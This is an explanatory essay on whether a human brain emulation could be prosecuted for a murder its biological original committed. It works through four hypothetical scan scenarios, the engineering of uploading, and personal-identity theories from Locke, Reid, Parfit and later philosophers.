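# Criminal responsibility of a brain emulation for crimes committed by its original

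## What is the question, and which cases does it cover?

A brain emulation, or upload, is software that reproduces the working of a particular person's brain closely enough to have that person's memories, character and behaviour. The original is the biological person whose brain supplied the pattern. If the original committed a crime and was later scanned, the emulation would remember the crime, and might be the only one left who does. The question is whether the state may prosecute and punish the emulation for that crime. Nobody has built an emulation of a human being, and no court has ruled on one. The available material consists of philosophical arguments, a few experiments on how people judge imagined cases, and current legal rules that apply, if at all, by analogy.

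Suppose that Dana commits a murder, and that the murder carries twenty years in prison. Four versions of her story pull the problems apart.

- Case A. After the murder, a scan destroys Dana's brain and yields one emulation. Her body is dead. Either the murderer is now running on a computer with twenty years to serve, or the murderer is dead and the software is a newcomer that has done nothing and remembers doing it.
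- Case B. The scan leaves Dana unharmed, and she and the emulation exist side by side. Dana can serve her own sentence. The problem is whether the emulation, which remembers the killing just as she does, owes one as well.
- Case C. A destructive scan yields two emulations. There is no original left to take the blame and nothing to choose between the copies. Punishing one of them would be arbitrary. Punishing both might mean forty years in prison for a twenty-year murder.
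- Case D. The scan came before the murder: Dana left the scanner alive and killed somebody afterwards. The emulation took no part in the killing and has no memory of it, but it does have the character that led her to it.

### How a brain would become software

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) is a roadmap that lays out the engineering idea, and the field still uses its definitions. Engineers would scan the structure of a particular brain in detail and build a software model that behaves in essentially the same way. They would need an inventory of the brain's parts and connections, and the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. A model built this way would reproduce Dana's grudge even if the engineers didn't understand how Dana's cortex stores it.

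A simulation matches a brain's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes behind them. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model can copy the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would probably make something up. An emulation would draw on the stored memory or report that it had none. A chatbot trained on Dana's letters is therefore not a suspect, even if it confesses, because it only imitates her.

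Sandberg and Bostrom also distinguish several grades of success. An "individual brain emulation" keeps most of one person's memories and skills and behaves more like that person's brain than like any other. A "mind emulation" is conscious as well. A "personal identity emulation" is one that people can correctly describe as a continuation of the original mind. The roadmap mostly sets aside the last two, which it treats as philosophical and hard to test. In Dana's case, an engineer could show that the software has her memories and temper without showing that it is Dana.

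Destructive scanning is the simpler route. A technician freezes the brain or fixes it with chemicals, cuts it into very thin slices and images each one, and software traces the neurons from slice to slice. The person does not survive biologically. Non-destructive scanning would leave the brain working, but it faces severe obstacles. The scanner would have to image the brain through the whole head, faster than the brain moves with each pulse and breath, without delivering enough energy to injure the person. Sandberg and Bostrom thought magnetic resonance imaging was the only non-invasive method that could meet those limits even in principle, but the diffusion of water molecules in living tissue limits its resolution to about 7.7 micrometres. The experts at their workshop wanted 5 nanometres in two of the three dimensions, more than a thousand times finer. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli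 and colleagues still describe mapping a brain's wiring as an inherently destructive process performed after death.

Engineers can therefore at least outline how cases A and C would work. Cases B and D require Dana to survive the scan, and nobody knows how to make that possible. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) describes another possibility, gradual uploading, in which tiny devices learn how each neuron behaves and replace the neurons one by one. As in case A, no biological brain remains at the end, but there is no moment at which Dana obviously dies. That would matter under any rule that ends a prosecution when the accused dies.

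*Whole Brain Emulation: Invasive vs. Non-Invasive Methods* (2014) argues that the method does not settle the question of identity, so the destruction of Dana's brain does not by itself show that Dana is gone. Anyone who claims that a procedure keeps or loses the person needs a reason that does not depend on whether the procedure is destructive.

A scan of preserved tissue records the brain's structure but not its activity. Some very recent memories may exist only as ongoing activity, so Sandberg and Bostrom expect the emulation to wake with amnesia for the period just before the scan, though they do not estimate how long that period is. If Dana goes straight from the murder to the scanner, the emulation in case A may not remember the murder.

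Emulating a human brain is a long way off. In September 2026 Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, announced the largest brain map to date, of a male fruit fly. It has just over 166,000 neurons, against 86 billion in a human brain, and they say a map of the human brain remains out of reach. An emulation would also need more than a wiring map, which leaves out the exact strength and delay of each connection, as Mineault (2026) points out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* He denies that anyone has uploaded even a fly. Earlier in the year the startup Eon Systems had shown software driving a virtual fly body, a demonstration covered in The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Some posts called it an upload, a description that Carboncopies' *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* rejected. Two weeks after the demonstration, according to The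 Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, researchers made a virtual fly move using a network based on a worm's wiring, so lifelike movement is weak evidence that a fly's brain has been emulated.

### Would there be anyone to punish?

The debate about Dana rests on an assumption, namely that the emulation is conscious and can understand a trial.

Chalmers argues for the consciousness half by imagining that Dana's neurons are replaced one at a time with components that do exactly what each neuron did. Her behaviour could not change, because every part would still send the same signals. Her experience might stop abruptly, fade gradually, or continue. If it stopped abruptly, her consciousness would have depended entirely on a single neuron, or on part of one. If it faded, a half-conscious Dana would wrongly insist that everything looked as bright as ever. Chalmers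 finds both implausible and concludes that her experience would continue even after every neuron had been replaced. The argument assumes that a component can copy everything relevant that a neuron does. Someone who thinks that consciousness needs living tissue can also accept that experience would fade, despite the odd consequence. Sandberg and Bostrom mention that the philosopher John Searle argued along those lines. Observing Dana would not settle the question, because the components would produce the same reports either way.

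If the assumption is false and the emulation feels nothing, most of the question disappears. Twenty years of confinement, whatever that would mean for software, would be no hardship for it, so nobody would be getting the punishment the murder deserves. There would still be a safety question about whether to let a program with Dana's dispositions control anything, and perhaps a question of evidence, since a working model of a murderer's memory would interest the police.

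An emulation, especially an early and faulty one, might also be conscious but too confused to follow what is going on. Courts do not ordinarily try an accused person in that state, so a prosecution would at least have to wait.

### One Dana, or somebody exactly like her?

Philosophers use "numerical identity" to mean being one and the same thing, as opposed to being exactly alike. Two cars of the same model and colour may be exactly alike, but if one of them hits a pedestrian, the police look for that particular car. Dana at fifty may be very unlike Dana at twenty and still be the same person, which is why a court can convict her of something she did thirty years ago.

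Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule and has the same kind of conscious states. If somebody kills the twin, Chalmers survives, so the twin is not Chalmers. Likeness alone does not make someone guilty of another person's crime either. If Dana had such a twin who spent the evening of the murder at home, the twin would be innocent, however murderous its character. Theories of personal identity disagree about whether the emulation is a different person from Dana, as the twin is, or the same person, as the older Dana is the same person as the younger.

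Case C adds a logical difficulty. If the two emulations, E1 and E2, are each numerically identical to Dana, then they are numerically identical to each other, because identity is symmetric and transitive. But they are clearly two, since they can run on machines in different cities and think different thoughts, and an operator can delete one while the other keeps running. So, provided there was only one Dana to begin with, they cannot both be her.

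That leaves two options: one of them is Dana, or neither is. Nothing favours E1 over E2, so it is hard to avoid concluding that neither is. But the single emulation in case A had at least a claim to be Dana. If a second copy is enough to defeat that claim, a murderer could clear her emulation of guilt by running the file twice, which would be a troubling result.

Philosophers use the term fission for cases in which one person is followed by two or more, each related to her as people normally are to their earlier selves. In the standard example, the two halves of one person's brain are transplanted into two different bodies. Chalmers reports the best-known response, from Derek Parfit, who held that the original is identical to neither successor but has the relation that matters in survival to both. Parfit's claim is about what a person facing the operation has reason to care about, so it would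 take a further argument to show who should be punished for the original's crimes.

Case B can look easier because one candidate still has the old body. In Chalmers's version, BioDave wakes up next to his emulation, DigiDave, and it seems natural that BioDave keeps Dave's possessions and friends because BioDave is Dave. Both have a motive to claim to be Dave when property is at stake, but in a murder trial the motives reverse, and Dana's emulation would have a motive to say that it is only a copy.

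### What the punishment would be for

How much this matters depends on why the state punishes. Writers on punishment usually give four aims, and different facts about the emulation are relevant to each.

Desert is the claim that a wrongdoer ought to be punished for the wrong done, even if nobody benefits. It concerns past conduct, so it depends on whether this individual committed the murder or, if not, whether some other tie to the murderer is strong enough to justify punishment. Desert does not seem to justify punishing the emulation in case D, whatever its character.

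Incapacitation means stopping an offender from offending again, so the past crime matters only as evidence of future danger. An emulation with Dana's temper is about as dangerous as Dana, so far as software can act in the world, whether it is her or merely like her. Reform means trying to change the offender for the better. If the traits that led to the murder are still there, somebody can try to alter them, perhaps by editing the software directly. Exact likeness is enough for both aims. But they apply to the emulation in case D nearly as well as to the one in case A, and locking up somebody who has done nothing, because of what they are like, is not what most people mean by punishment.

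The threat of punishing the emulation can deter Dana only if she cares, while planning the murder, about what will happen to it. If she expects to wake up as the emulation, a threat to imprison it is a threat to her. If she thinks of it as a stranger, the threat will do little to deter her, unless she cares about it as people care about their children. Deterrence therefore depends on what she believes about the emulation, even if that belief is false.

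### Whom do the police arrest?

People were arguing about this before the academic literature on uploading had got far. In March 1997, members of the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technological change, were discussing which of two copies would have to go to work on Monday. In *Re: Uploading (Who is Who?)*, Shawn Johnson (1997) asked whom the police would arrest if he murdered his wife and duplicated himself just before they came. If they arrested only the original, he expected criminals to rush to duplicate themselves so as to get away with it on at least one line of existence. If they arrested both, the two would have to stand trial together, which he found strange.

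Criminals might not rush to duplicate themselves under a rule of arresting only the original, because the original would still go to prison. Duplication helps him only if he regards the copy's freedom as his own, and someone who thinks that way is close to admitting that the copy committed the crime. But criminals can be inconsistent, and a false hope of escape could still lead them to duplicate themselves.

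Robert Schrader (1997), replying under the same heading, saw no difficulty in trying the duplicates together, because courts routinely hold joint trials and the two had been the same person at the time of the crime. Taken strictly, the claim that they had been the same person conflicts with the logic of fission, though he may have meant only that they shared a past. He also noticed that each duplicate could testify against the other from memory and would have an incentive to do so.

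Johnson expected punishment to become obsolete, since it does not undo the crime. He looked forward to some kind of "neural restructuring" that would remove the causes of crime, and asked whether it would be permissible to force it on criminals. He thought restructuring was preferable to prison or death.

The reply that has held up best came from Anders Sandberg, who later co-wrote the emulation roadmap. Sandberg (1997) first told a science-fiction story about an amoeba-like alien that escaped punishment by dividing, after which both halves pleaded innocence and pointed out that they were under age. More seriously, he suggested that a society with copying would have to redefine guilt a little. All copies would be equally responsible for what happened in their shared past, and all should be punished for it. Under this rule, the emulation is guilty in case A, the emulation and Dana are both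 guilty in case B, and both emulations are guilty in case C. The emulation is innocent in case D, because the murder happened after it and Dana had separated. Sandberg gave no argument for the rule and did not discuss how long each copy should serve. In the same message he proposed that copies should divide the original's possessions between them, but he did not explain why property should be divided when guilt is not.

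## Is the emulation the person who committed the crime?

Sandberg's rule makes the emulation in case A guilty, but he gave no argument for the rule. The simplest argument would be that the emulation is numerically identical to Dana. Courts may ordinarily punish only the offender, so a conviction would depend on whether that is true. Philosophers have argued for more than three centuries about what makes someone the same person over time, and punishment was one of their concerns from early on. Courts don't have to follow any of their theories, which rest mostly on imagined cases.

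### Locke's forensic person

In a chapter added to the second edition of *An essay concerning human understanding* (1694), the English philosopher John Locke distinguished the man from the person. A man is a living human animal, and he remains the same man as long as the same life continues, even if the matter in his body changes. A person is a thinking being that can consider itself as itself at different times and places. To be the person who did something, you need a consciousness that reaches back to that act. Most readers take this to mean that you must remember doing it.

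Locke's best-known example is a prince whose soul, carrying all the prince's memories, enters the body of a cobbler after the cobbler's soul has left. Locke thought everybody would see that the result is the same person as the prince, "accountable only for the prince's actions". He is still the same man as the cobbler, and the neighbours would go on taking him for the cobbler. On this view, if the prince had killed somebody the week before, the person now in the cobbler's body would be accountable for the killing.

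Locke called "person" a forensic term, "appropriating actions and their merit". People use it to assign acts, with their credit or blame, to whoever should answer for them. He applied this to punishment. If Socrates had thoughts in his sleep that he was never conscious of when awake, Locke argued, punishing the waking Socrates for them would be as wrong as punishing one twin for what the other did because they look alike. He also argued that punishing someone for deeds in an earlier life that he could never be made to remember would be no different from creating him miserable.

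In Locke's day, courts punished people for what they did when drunk, whether or not they remembered it. Locke thought this was right, but only because the drunkard could not prove that he had forgotten what the prosecution could prove he did. He thought that on Judgement Day, when nothing would be hidden, nobody would have to answer for what he knew nothing of.

The emulation looks guilty by this test, since it remembers committing the murder. Dana's move from a brain to a computer is no obstacle. Locke wrote that if a man's consciousness went with his little finger when it was cut off, the finger would be the person and would have to admit yesterday's actions as its own.

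The verdict is less secure because Locke couldn't rule out that a thinking being might seem to remember doing something that another being did. He trusted that God, being good, would not transfer to one creature the consciousness that makes another deserve punishment. In case A a technician makes the transfer, so the emulation could plead that it is innocent and has only received someone else's memory of the crime. Yet in the same passage Locke allowed that if the same consciousness can pass from one thinking substance to another, the two make one person. He gave no test for distinguishing a transferred consciousness from a convincing false memory. He may not have seen a need for one because, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal identity*, he did not necessarily regard such cases as real possibilities.

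Some scholars read Locke's "appropriating" as taking possession, so that my acts are the ones I claim as mine. On that reading, an emulation that disowned the murder would have a defence. Beck (2013), in *Am I My Brother's Keeper?*, argues that this misreads the verb, which in the seventeenth century could also mean assigning something to its proper owner. He adds a theological point from the Locke scholar Shelley Weinberg. If God is to judge people justly, there must be a fact about who did what that doesn't depend on what they recall or admit. Beck's reading fits the text better, and it is the only one of the two that a criminal court could accept.

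### Reid's officer, and the repair

The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid, in *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* (1785), found a contradiction in the memory test. A boy is beaten for robbing an orchard, captures an enemy flag in his first battle as a young officer, and becomes a general late in life. The officer remembers the beating. The general remembers capturing the flag but has forgotten the beating. By the memory test, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, so the general is the boy. But the general does not remember the beating, so by the same test he is not the boy. If the boy had committed murder instead of robbing an orchard, the test would imply that the general is both guilty and innocent of the murder.

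Reid also accused Locke of confusing identity with the evidence for it. My memory of doing something is good evidence that I did it, but it cannot make me the one who did it, any more than a witness's testimony makes the event happen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reid on Memory and Personal Identity*, he held that memory is neither necessary nor sufficient for being the same person. This is awkward for Dana's prosecutor, because memory is ordinarily good evidence only because the one way to get a vivid, accurate memory of committing a murder is to commit one. A brain scanner might provide a second way. Even a sincere, full and accurate confession from the emulation would then not show that it was the murderer.

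Later philosophers revised the memory test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005) describes the changes, most of which come from Sydney Shoemaker and Derek Parfit. Critics had objected that remembering an act already presupposes having done it, so Shoemaker and Parfit defined a broader notion, quasi-memory. A person quasi-remembers an experience if somebody had it and that experience caused the person's present memory of it in the right way. The emulation can quasi-remember the murder whether or not it is Dana, so the prosecutor can appeal to the memory without assuming what she has to prove.

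To deal with the case of the general, they replaced direct memory with a chain of psychological links. These links include memories, intentions later carried out, lasting beliefs and desires, and similarities of character. Two stages of a life are strongly connected if enough direct links hold between them. Parfit's threshold was at least half the number that hold from one day to the next in nearly every actual life. Psychological continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connections. Someone today is the person who committed a past crime if such a chain joins the two and no other chain joins the criminal to anyone else today. On this account, the general is the same person as the boy because a chain connects them through the officer.

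The requirement of many links also means that copying a single memory does not make the recipient the same person as the original. The encyclopedia describes a volunteer who receives one memory trace of another person's walk in Antarctica and plainly does not become the walker. Likewise, a stranger given only Dana's memory of the murder would not become Dana. Dana's emulation has the rest of her psychology too. In case A it is the only candidate, so it meets the uniqueness condition. The remaining question is whether a scan and a computer file count as the right kind of causal route.

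### Does the cause have to be a brain?

Supporters of psychological continuity disagree about what must cause it. Mertsalov (2023) defends the psychological theory as the best fit for moral responsibility in *Преимущества психологической теории тождества личности в вопросе о моральной ответственности*. He reports that Walter Glannon accepts only the normal cause, the continued existence of the brain or body, while Parfit was generally willing to accept any cause. Under Glannon's condition, the emulation is not Dana, however perfect the scan, though someone who received her living brain in a transplant would be. Under Parfit's view, the emulation is Dana.

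Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an unusual cause hardly matters if the effect is just as good. For example, a person whose artificial eyes gave reliable visual experiences would be seeing, even though those experiences had an abnormal cause. The argument is fair if the effect is what we care about, as it may well be for someone deciding whether to be scanned. But a criminal court also cares about origins, because two people can be alike in every respect when only one of them is guilty.

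Anyone who thinks guilt requires the original brain still has to explain why the tissue matters. Reliability doesn't explain it, because a sufficiently good scanner would be reliable too. Interruption is a better explanation, since nothing of Dana is running between the scan and the start of the emulation, which might be ten years later. But surgeons sometimes cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops, and nobody thinks that this operation would clear a burglar of guilt. A defender of the brain requirement can answer that the patient's brain was there the whole time. That answer has little to do with psychology and relies on the claim that a person is partly a physical organ, which the defender could have made without appealing to interruption.

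Gradual uploading makes the brain requirement harder to apply. If tiny devices replace Dana's neurons one at a time, she is guilty before the first replacement and, if a brain is necessary, no longer exists after the last. Either her guilt ended when one particular neuron was replaced, or it diminished gradually over the whole process. A defender of the requirement could accept that guilt diminishes gradually, but it would then be difficult to decide how severe her sentence should be. This doesn't refute the requirement, but it makes Parfit's version more natural for anyone who started from a psychological account of identity.

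Mertsalov agrees with Parfit but adds that blame is appropriate only if the person still has the moral capacities, and the attitude towards others, that went into the act. In his example, Tom did something selfish five years ago. If Tom has since rid himself of his greed, contempt for him is no longer appropriate. An emulation started straight after the murder would easily meet this condition, because it would have Dana's attitudes unchanged. Mertsalov uses "the same person" for any psychological continuity, even if it branches, and treats numerical identity as the special case without branching. In case A nothing branches, so the emulation is Dana in both senses.

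The philosopher Marya Schechtman objects that the chain loses what made Locke's theory attractive. According to Beck, she argues that direct consciousness of an act explains why it is my fault, while a long chain of overlapping links explains at most that it happened because of me. This may be a problem for the general who has forgotten the orchard. But if the scan didn't miss the last few hours, the emulation in case A remembers the killing directly and doesn't need the intermediate links.

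### The murderer as an animal

Animalists reject the psychological starting point. They hold that each of us is a human organism, and that a past or future being is you only if its organism is biologically continuous with yours. Their main argument is that you were once a fetus and could end up in a permanent vegetative state. You would have no psychology to speak of in either condition, so psychological continuity cannot be what makes you the same individual throughout your life. On this view, Dana in case A was an animal that died on the scanning table, and the emulation is not the murderer because it is not an animal.

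The usual objection to animalism uses brain transplants. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, someone commits a crime and then donates his cerebrum, the part of the brain that supports thought and memory. The recipient remembers the crime and looks forward to getting away with it. According to animalism, the offender is still lying in the other bed, mindless. If only the offender deserves punishment, the recipient deserves none, which the encyclopedia describes as hard to believe. Mertsalov extends the example to a future in which people have their brains moved into new bodies as casually as they change clothes, and each move wipes out all responsibility for the past.

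These examples count against animalism, but they don't show that the emulation is Dana. In each, an organ moves from one skull to another. Anyone who thinks a person goes where her brain goes can agree that the transplant patient is the criminal and still deny that the emulation is, because no part of Dana went into the computer.

The animalist David DeGrazia replies that in the world as we know it, psychological continuity never occurs without biological continuity, so animalism gives the right answers about responsibility in practice. Exceptions are hypothetical for now, and he is willing to accept odd verdicts on them. This is a reasonable defence of animalism today, but it doesn't help with Dana's case, which is such an exception. David Shoemaker (2016) raises a deeper objection in *The Stony Metaphysical Heart of Animalism*. He argues that animal survival consists of processes like circulation,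 ventilation and digestion, and that none of these explains why an action is mine. They only sustain the psychological relations that do explain it.

### Not Dana, but answerable for what she did?

Another animalist, Eric Olson, separates responsibility from identity. In his central example, as Shoemaker recounts it, Prince dies during an operation, and several days later technicians build a perfect replica of his body and install his preserved cerebrum in it. Olson says that the result, whom he calls Duplicate, is not Prince. He thinks it might still be right to hold Duplicate accountable for what Prince did, because accountability seems to depend on psychological continuity. If so, our intuition that the guilty party goes where the memories go is right about accountability, and we have mistaken it for evidence about identity.

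The example is less decisive than it looks. Shoemaker points out that an opponent can deny that Duplicate is a duplicate. If psychological continuity can bridge a gap in the life of the body, and there is only one candidate, Duplicate may be Prince. Duplicate also has Prince's own cerebrum, which makes him more like the transplant patient than the emulation. To get the same result for case A, Olson's supporter would have to change the example so that no tissue is passed on, and some of the people who blamed Duplicate might not blame his replacement in the new version.

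Shoemaker goes further than Olson and argues for loosening the tie between identity and all our practical concerns. He argues that owning an action is a relation between an agent and an action, while identity is a relation that a thing has to itself, so there is no reason to expect them always to go together. If five people rob a bank, each is fully responsible for the robbery, although none of them is identical to the group that carried it out. If a father orders his children to run around breaking the valuables in your house, the damage is his doing, although he broke nothing himself. Shoemaker also distinguishes ownership from psychological continuity. Someone might slide gradually into a fugue state, an episode in which his values change completely, and slide gradually out again. He would remain psychologically continuous throughout, but the acts performed during the fugue would not be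 his. Shoemaker proposes that ownership depends on whether the particular values and concerns that produced the act are still in place.

The robbers and the father show that someone can be responsible for an act without being the person who performed it. But each of them did something at the time. One robber held the gun, another kept watch, and the father gave the order. The emulation did not exist on the night of the murder unless it is Dana. To show that responsibility can pass to someone who came into existence after the act, Shoemaker has to rely on imagined cases of division and duplication, where people's judgements are much less steady than about bank robbers.

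Gurba (2023), in *Can Views on Personal Identity Be Neutral about Ethics?*, disagrees with Olson and Shoemaker and maintains that any account of our identity over time has ethical implications. There is at least one in case A. If a court may punish only the offender, Olson's position doesn't support a conviction. The emulation would be answerable for the murder but exempt from punishment, because the offender was an animal that is now dead. A prosecutor who agreed with Olson would have to ask for a different rule, under which someone can deserve punishment without being the same person as the offender.

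Beck defends the psychological theory, but he denies that a theory of identity has to explain responsibility. He argues that the capacity for responsibility is part of being a person, but that the conditions for remaining the same thing need not mention every feature of things of that kind. Every electron has spin, for example, but spin is not part of what makes it the same electron over time. If Beck is right, an animalist can maintain that Dana is dead without having to justify the consequences for criminal law.

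### Souls, stories and the closest continuer

Many people outside philosophy think that a person is, or has, a soul. Philosophers call such views non-reductive because they treat being the same person as a further fact, beyond facts about brains, bodies and memories. On such a view, the emulation is Dana if and only if it has her soul, however perfectly it reproduces her psychology, and nobody could find out whether it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if souls carry no particular memories or character, even living people might receive a new one every birthday without anybody noticing.

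Courts don't currently have to establish where a person's soul is, because everyone assumes that a soul stays with its body. There is no such settled assumption about computers, and a prosecutor who had to prove beyond reasonable doubt where Dana's soul had gone would lose. A believer in souls could stipulate that souls follow memories, but then memories alone would determine whether the emulation is Dana.

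Reid's own view belongs in this family and gives a firmer answer. He held that a person is a thinking thing that exists continuously, and that two beings with different beginnings can never be the same. The emulation began later than Dana, on a date the laboratory can supply, so it is a second being unless Dana's thinking self existed all through the scan and moved into the machine. Joseph Butler, the bishop and philosopher whose criticism of Locke Reid endorsed, objected that on Locke's theory today's self would be only "another like self or person coming in its room, and mistaken for it". Butler meant this as an absurdity, but it fairly describes what opponents of uploading think happens in case A.

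Schechtman once proposed asking instead which acts belong in the story that a person can correctly tell about their own life. The emulation will tell Dana's story in the first person, including the murder. It could also tell a story in which it came into existence with a dead woman's memories. The stories differ only over whether the emulation is Dana, so we need to know that before we can say which one is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same objection in general terms, arguing that narrative identity presupposes numerical identity and cannot replace it.

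In later work, Schechtman ties identity to living one continuous human life, which depends partly on how other people treat someone. She applies this to fission and not to uploading. If it were extended to case A, the answer would depend on whether Dana's family, employer and bank treated the emulation as they had treated Dana. A court's decision to try the emulation as Dana would then help to make it Dana, which would weaken a defence that it is someone else.

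Robert Nozick's closest continuer theory, from *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), is designed for cases with several candidates, but it also covers case A. A later being is you if its characteristics are caused by yours, it resembles and continues you closely enough, and no other candidate does so as closely. The emulation has no competitor because Dana's body was destroyed, so it is Dana if it is close enough. That depends on how much the loss of her body matters compared with the survival of her whole mind. Nozick thought the weights could depend partly on what the person herself cared about. This is uncomfortable for judgments of guilt, because a murderer's emulation could be innocent on the grounds that she sincerely regarded her body as essential to her, rather than thinking of herself as pure pattern.

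### Starting from responsibility instead

Monton (2014), in *Morality Grounds Personal Identity*, reverses the order followed so far, in which identity is settled before guilt. Suppose Sally does something wrong just before a drastic procedure, such as a brain transplant or teletransportation. Most philosophers would ask whether the person after the procedure is Sally in order to learn whether that person is responsible, whereas Monton asks whether that person is responsible and takes the answer to settle whether she is Sally.

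Monton appeals to responsibility because nothing else seems able to settle whether old and new Sally are the same person. He assumes that people extend through time as roads extend through space, with earlier and later parts, and that any collection of parts, however scattered, makes up an object. Even one day of Barack Obama and one day of Dick Cheney make up an object, "Obacheny". So one object ends when old Sally enters the machine, and another includes both old and new Sally. A complete list of particles and memories would not show which of these objects is a person. Monton thinks that moral facts do, because being a person is partly being the sort of thing that can bear responsibility. Later parts belong to the same person as earlier ones if a chain of responsibility joins them. Direct responsibility would be too strict a test, because Sarah at eighty is not to blame for the gum she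 stole at three, though she is the same person. People are also responsible for good conduct, including simply not kicking anyone, so the chain continues through uneventful days.

Monton also assumes that moral truths are objective. He acknowledges that if morality is relative to a community, so is survival. In a community that held emulations responsible, Dana would have survived the scan, while in another she might be dead.

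If a court may punish only the offender, the prosecutor has to show that the emulation is Dana before she can blame it for the murder. But if she relies on Monton's theory to show that it is Dana, she has to show first that it is to blame. The emulation could fairly object that this is circular. Monton himself avoids the circle by treating responsibility as basic and deriving identity from it. It is then still true that only the offender is responsible, but this no longer gives a court a reason to convict or acquit anybody. The court needs some other reason, and for hard cases Monton recommends only careful and unbiased moral reflection. In Dana's case, that would presumably mean considering her memories, her grudge and the missing brain, which are the same facts already in dispute under the other theories.

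Shoemaker's example of a father and his children is another problem for the reversal. The father is responsible for what his children broke. If being responsible for an act makes someone the person who did it, the father and his children are one person, which is absurd. Monton could limit his relation to responsibility for what one did oneself, but then he would be using "oneself" to explain what it is to be the same person.

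A weaker version of the strategy is not circular. Judgements about responsibility can serve as evidence for or against a theory of identity without being what makes people identical. Locke and his critics all argued this way, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and so does everyone who uses the transplanted criminal against animalism. The strategy works when people are surer of the judgement than of the theory. Most people are fairly sure that the man who wakes up with the criminal's cerebrum is responsible for the crime. There is much less agreement about a computer program with the same memories, and anyone who starts out convinced that the emulation is guilty has assumed the point in dispute.

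| Account | Is the emulation in case A Dana? | Consequence if only the offender may be punished |
|---|---|---|
| Locke's memory test | Yes, if her consciousness really passed to it | Guilty of what it remembers |
| Psychological continuity, any cause | Yes | Guilty |
| Psychological continuity, brain required | No | Innocent |
| Animal or bodily identity | No | Innocent; the murderer is dead |
| Animal identity, with responsibility following psychology (Olson) | No | Answerable, but not punishable under this rule |
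| Soul | Only if her soul moved | Nobody could prove guilt |
| Reid's continuous thinking thing | No, unless it moved without a break | Innocent |
| Self-told story | Depends on a prior answer about identity | No independent verdict |
| Shared human life | Depends on how others treat it | Varies with social practice |
| Closest continuer | Yes, if close enough without a body | Guilty if close enough |
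| Responsibility first (Monton) | Yes, if it is responsible | Needs a separate reason for blame |

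## Could it deserve punishment without being the same person?

On several of these accounts, the emulation goes free only because it is not Dana and a court may punish only the person who committed the crime. A prosecutor could challenge that rule instead of arguing about who the emulation is. Some philosophers have made arguments that could help, but these are about imagined cases and use existing law only as an analogy.

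### Excused on a technicality

In *Does Division Multiply Desert?*, Pummer (2014) imagines that he has murdered an old woman. He soon sincerely repents, and punishing him would do nobody any good, but believers in desert think he ought to suffer for the murder anyway. After a road accident, surgeons put each half of his brain into a separate cloned body, producing two men whom Pummer calls Lefty and Righty. Either half can support a normal life, so if only one had survived, the man who received it would have been the killer. But both survived, and Lefty and Righty cannot both be the killer, for the same reason that E1 and E2 cannot both be Dana in case C.

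Pummer calls Lefty and Righty the killer's continuers, meaning that each would have been the killer if the other had not existed. Lefty might ask the court how he can deserve punishment for what someone else did. That would be a very good question from an ordinary defendant, but Pummer thinks Lefty can easily be answered, because he is that person's continuer. Only "a technicality involving the logic of identity" stops Lefty from being the killer, and Pummer finds it deeply implausible that desert for a murder could depend on whether Righty also survived.

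The principle behind this, which Pummer calls Irrelevance of Others, is that the mere existence of another person cannot change how much punishment someone deserves. In case C, it means a murderer cannot clear her emulation of guilt by running the file twice. Pummer also uses the principle to argue that each continuer deserves the full sentence, which is a separate problem.

Somebody might object that if Dana ceased to exist when she divided, she has in effect already suffered the death penalty. Pummer replies that dividing is at least as good for the killer as ordinary survival. If the killer knew that his brain was about to split, he would have no selfish reason to take a pill that dissolved one half so that he would survive as the other.

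The argument can extend a guilty verdict from one case to another, but it cannot establish the first guilty verdict. An animalist denies that any software would have been Dana, however few copies there were, so on that view the emulations in case C are not her continuers. A judge who acquits the emulation in case A on animalist grounds can therefore acquit both emulations in case C without relying on a technicality. The same applies in case B, where the emulation is Dana's continuer only if it would have been Dana had she not survived the scan.

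### Keeping the identity rule

A defender of the rule can start by denying Irrelevance of Others, since a person's standing often depends on who else exists. The runner-up in an election would have been president if the winner had not stood, but she can't sign bills, and that is not a mere technicality. Perhaps Lefty likewise can't deserve the murderer's punishment just because he would have been the murderer if Righty had died. But the comparison is weaker than it looks, because a president needs the most votes and the runner-up didn't get them. Lefty has every physical and psychological tie to the killer that he would have had in that case. If identity consists of such ties, it is hard to see what he lacks that could matter to desert.

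A defender who believes in souls can say that Lefty may not have the killer's soul. On this view, one of the two men is the killer and the other is innocent, and nobody can find out which is which.

Pummer notes that the rule and Irrelevance of Others no longer conflict if we accept the philosopher David Lewis's view of division. Lewis held that when a person divides, there were two people all along, who shared a body and a history until the division, as two roads may share a stretch before they fork. On this view, two people committed Dana's murder, and each emulation is the later part of one of them, so a court could convict both without punishing anyone for another person's act. But this is an odd way of counting, because whether one person or two pulled the trigger would depend on what a technician did with a computer file years afterwards.

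Finally, the defender can deny that anyone ever deserves punishment, which removes the conflict between the identity rule and Irrelevance of Others. Pummer suspects that most people who are attracted to the idea of deserved punishment would rather restrict the identity rule to ordinary lives, in which nobody divides. He is probably right. But the rule protects people from being punished for what others did, and anyone who relaxes it for continuers should be able to explain why a continuer deserves punishment. Pummer deliberately leaves this open.

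### Parfit's extreme conclusion

Derek Parfit sketched an argument that would make the search unnecessary. In Pummer's summary, desert requires identity to be a further fact, as non-reductive views hold, but there is no such further fact, so nobody deserves punishment. That would include both the emulation and Dana, even if the police found Dana standing over the body. A state could still lock either of them up to deter others or to keep people safe.

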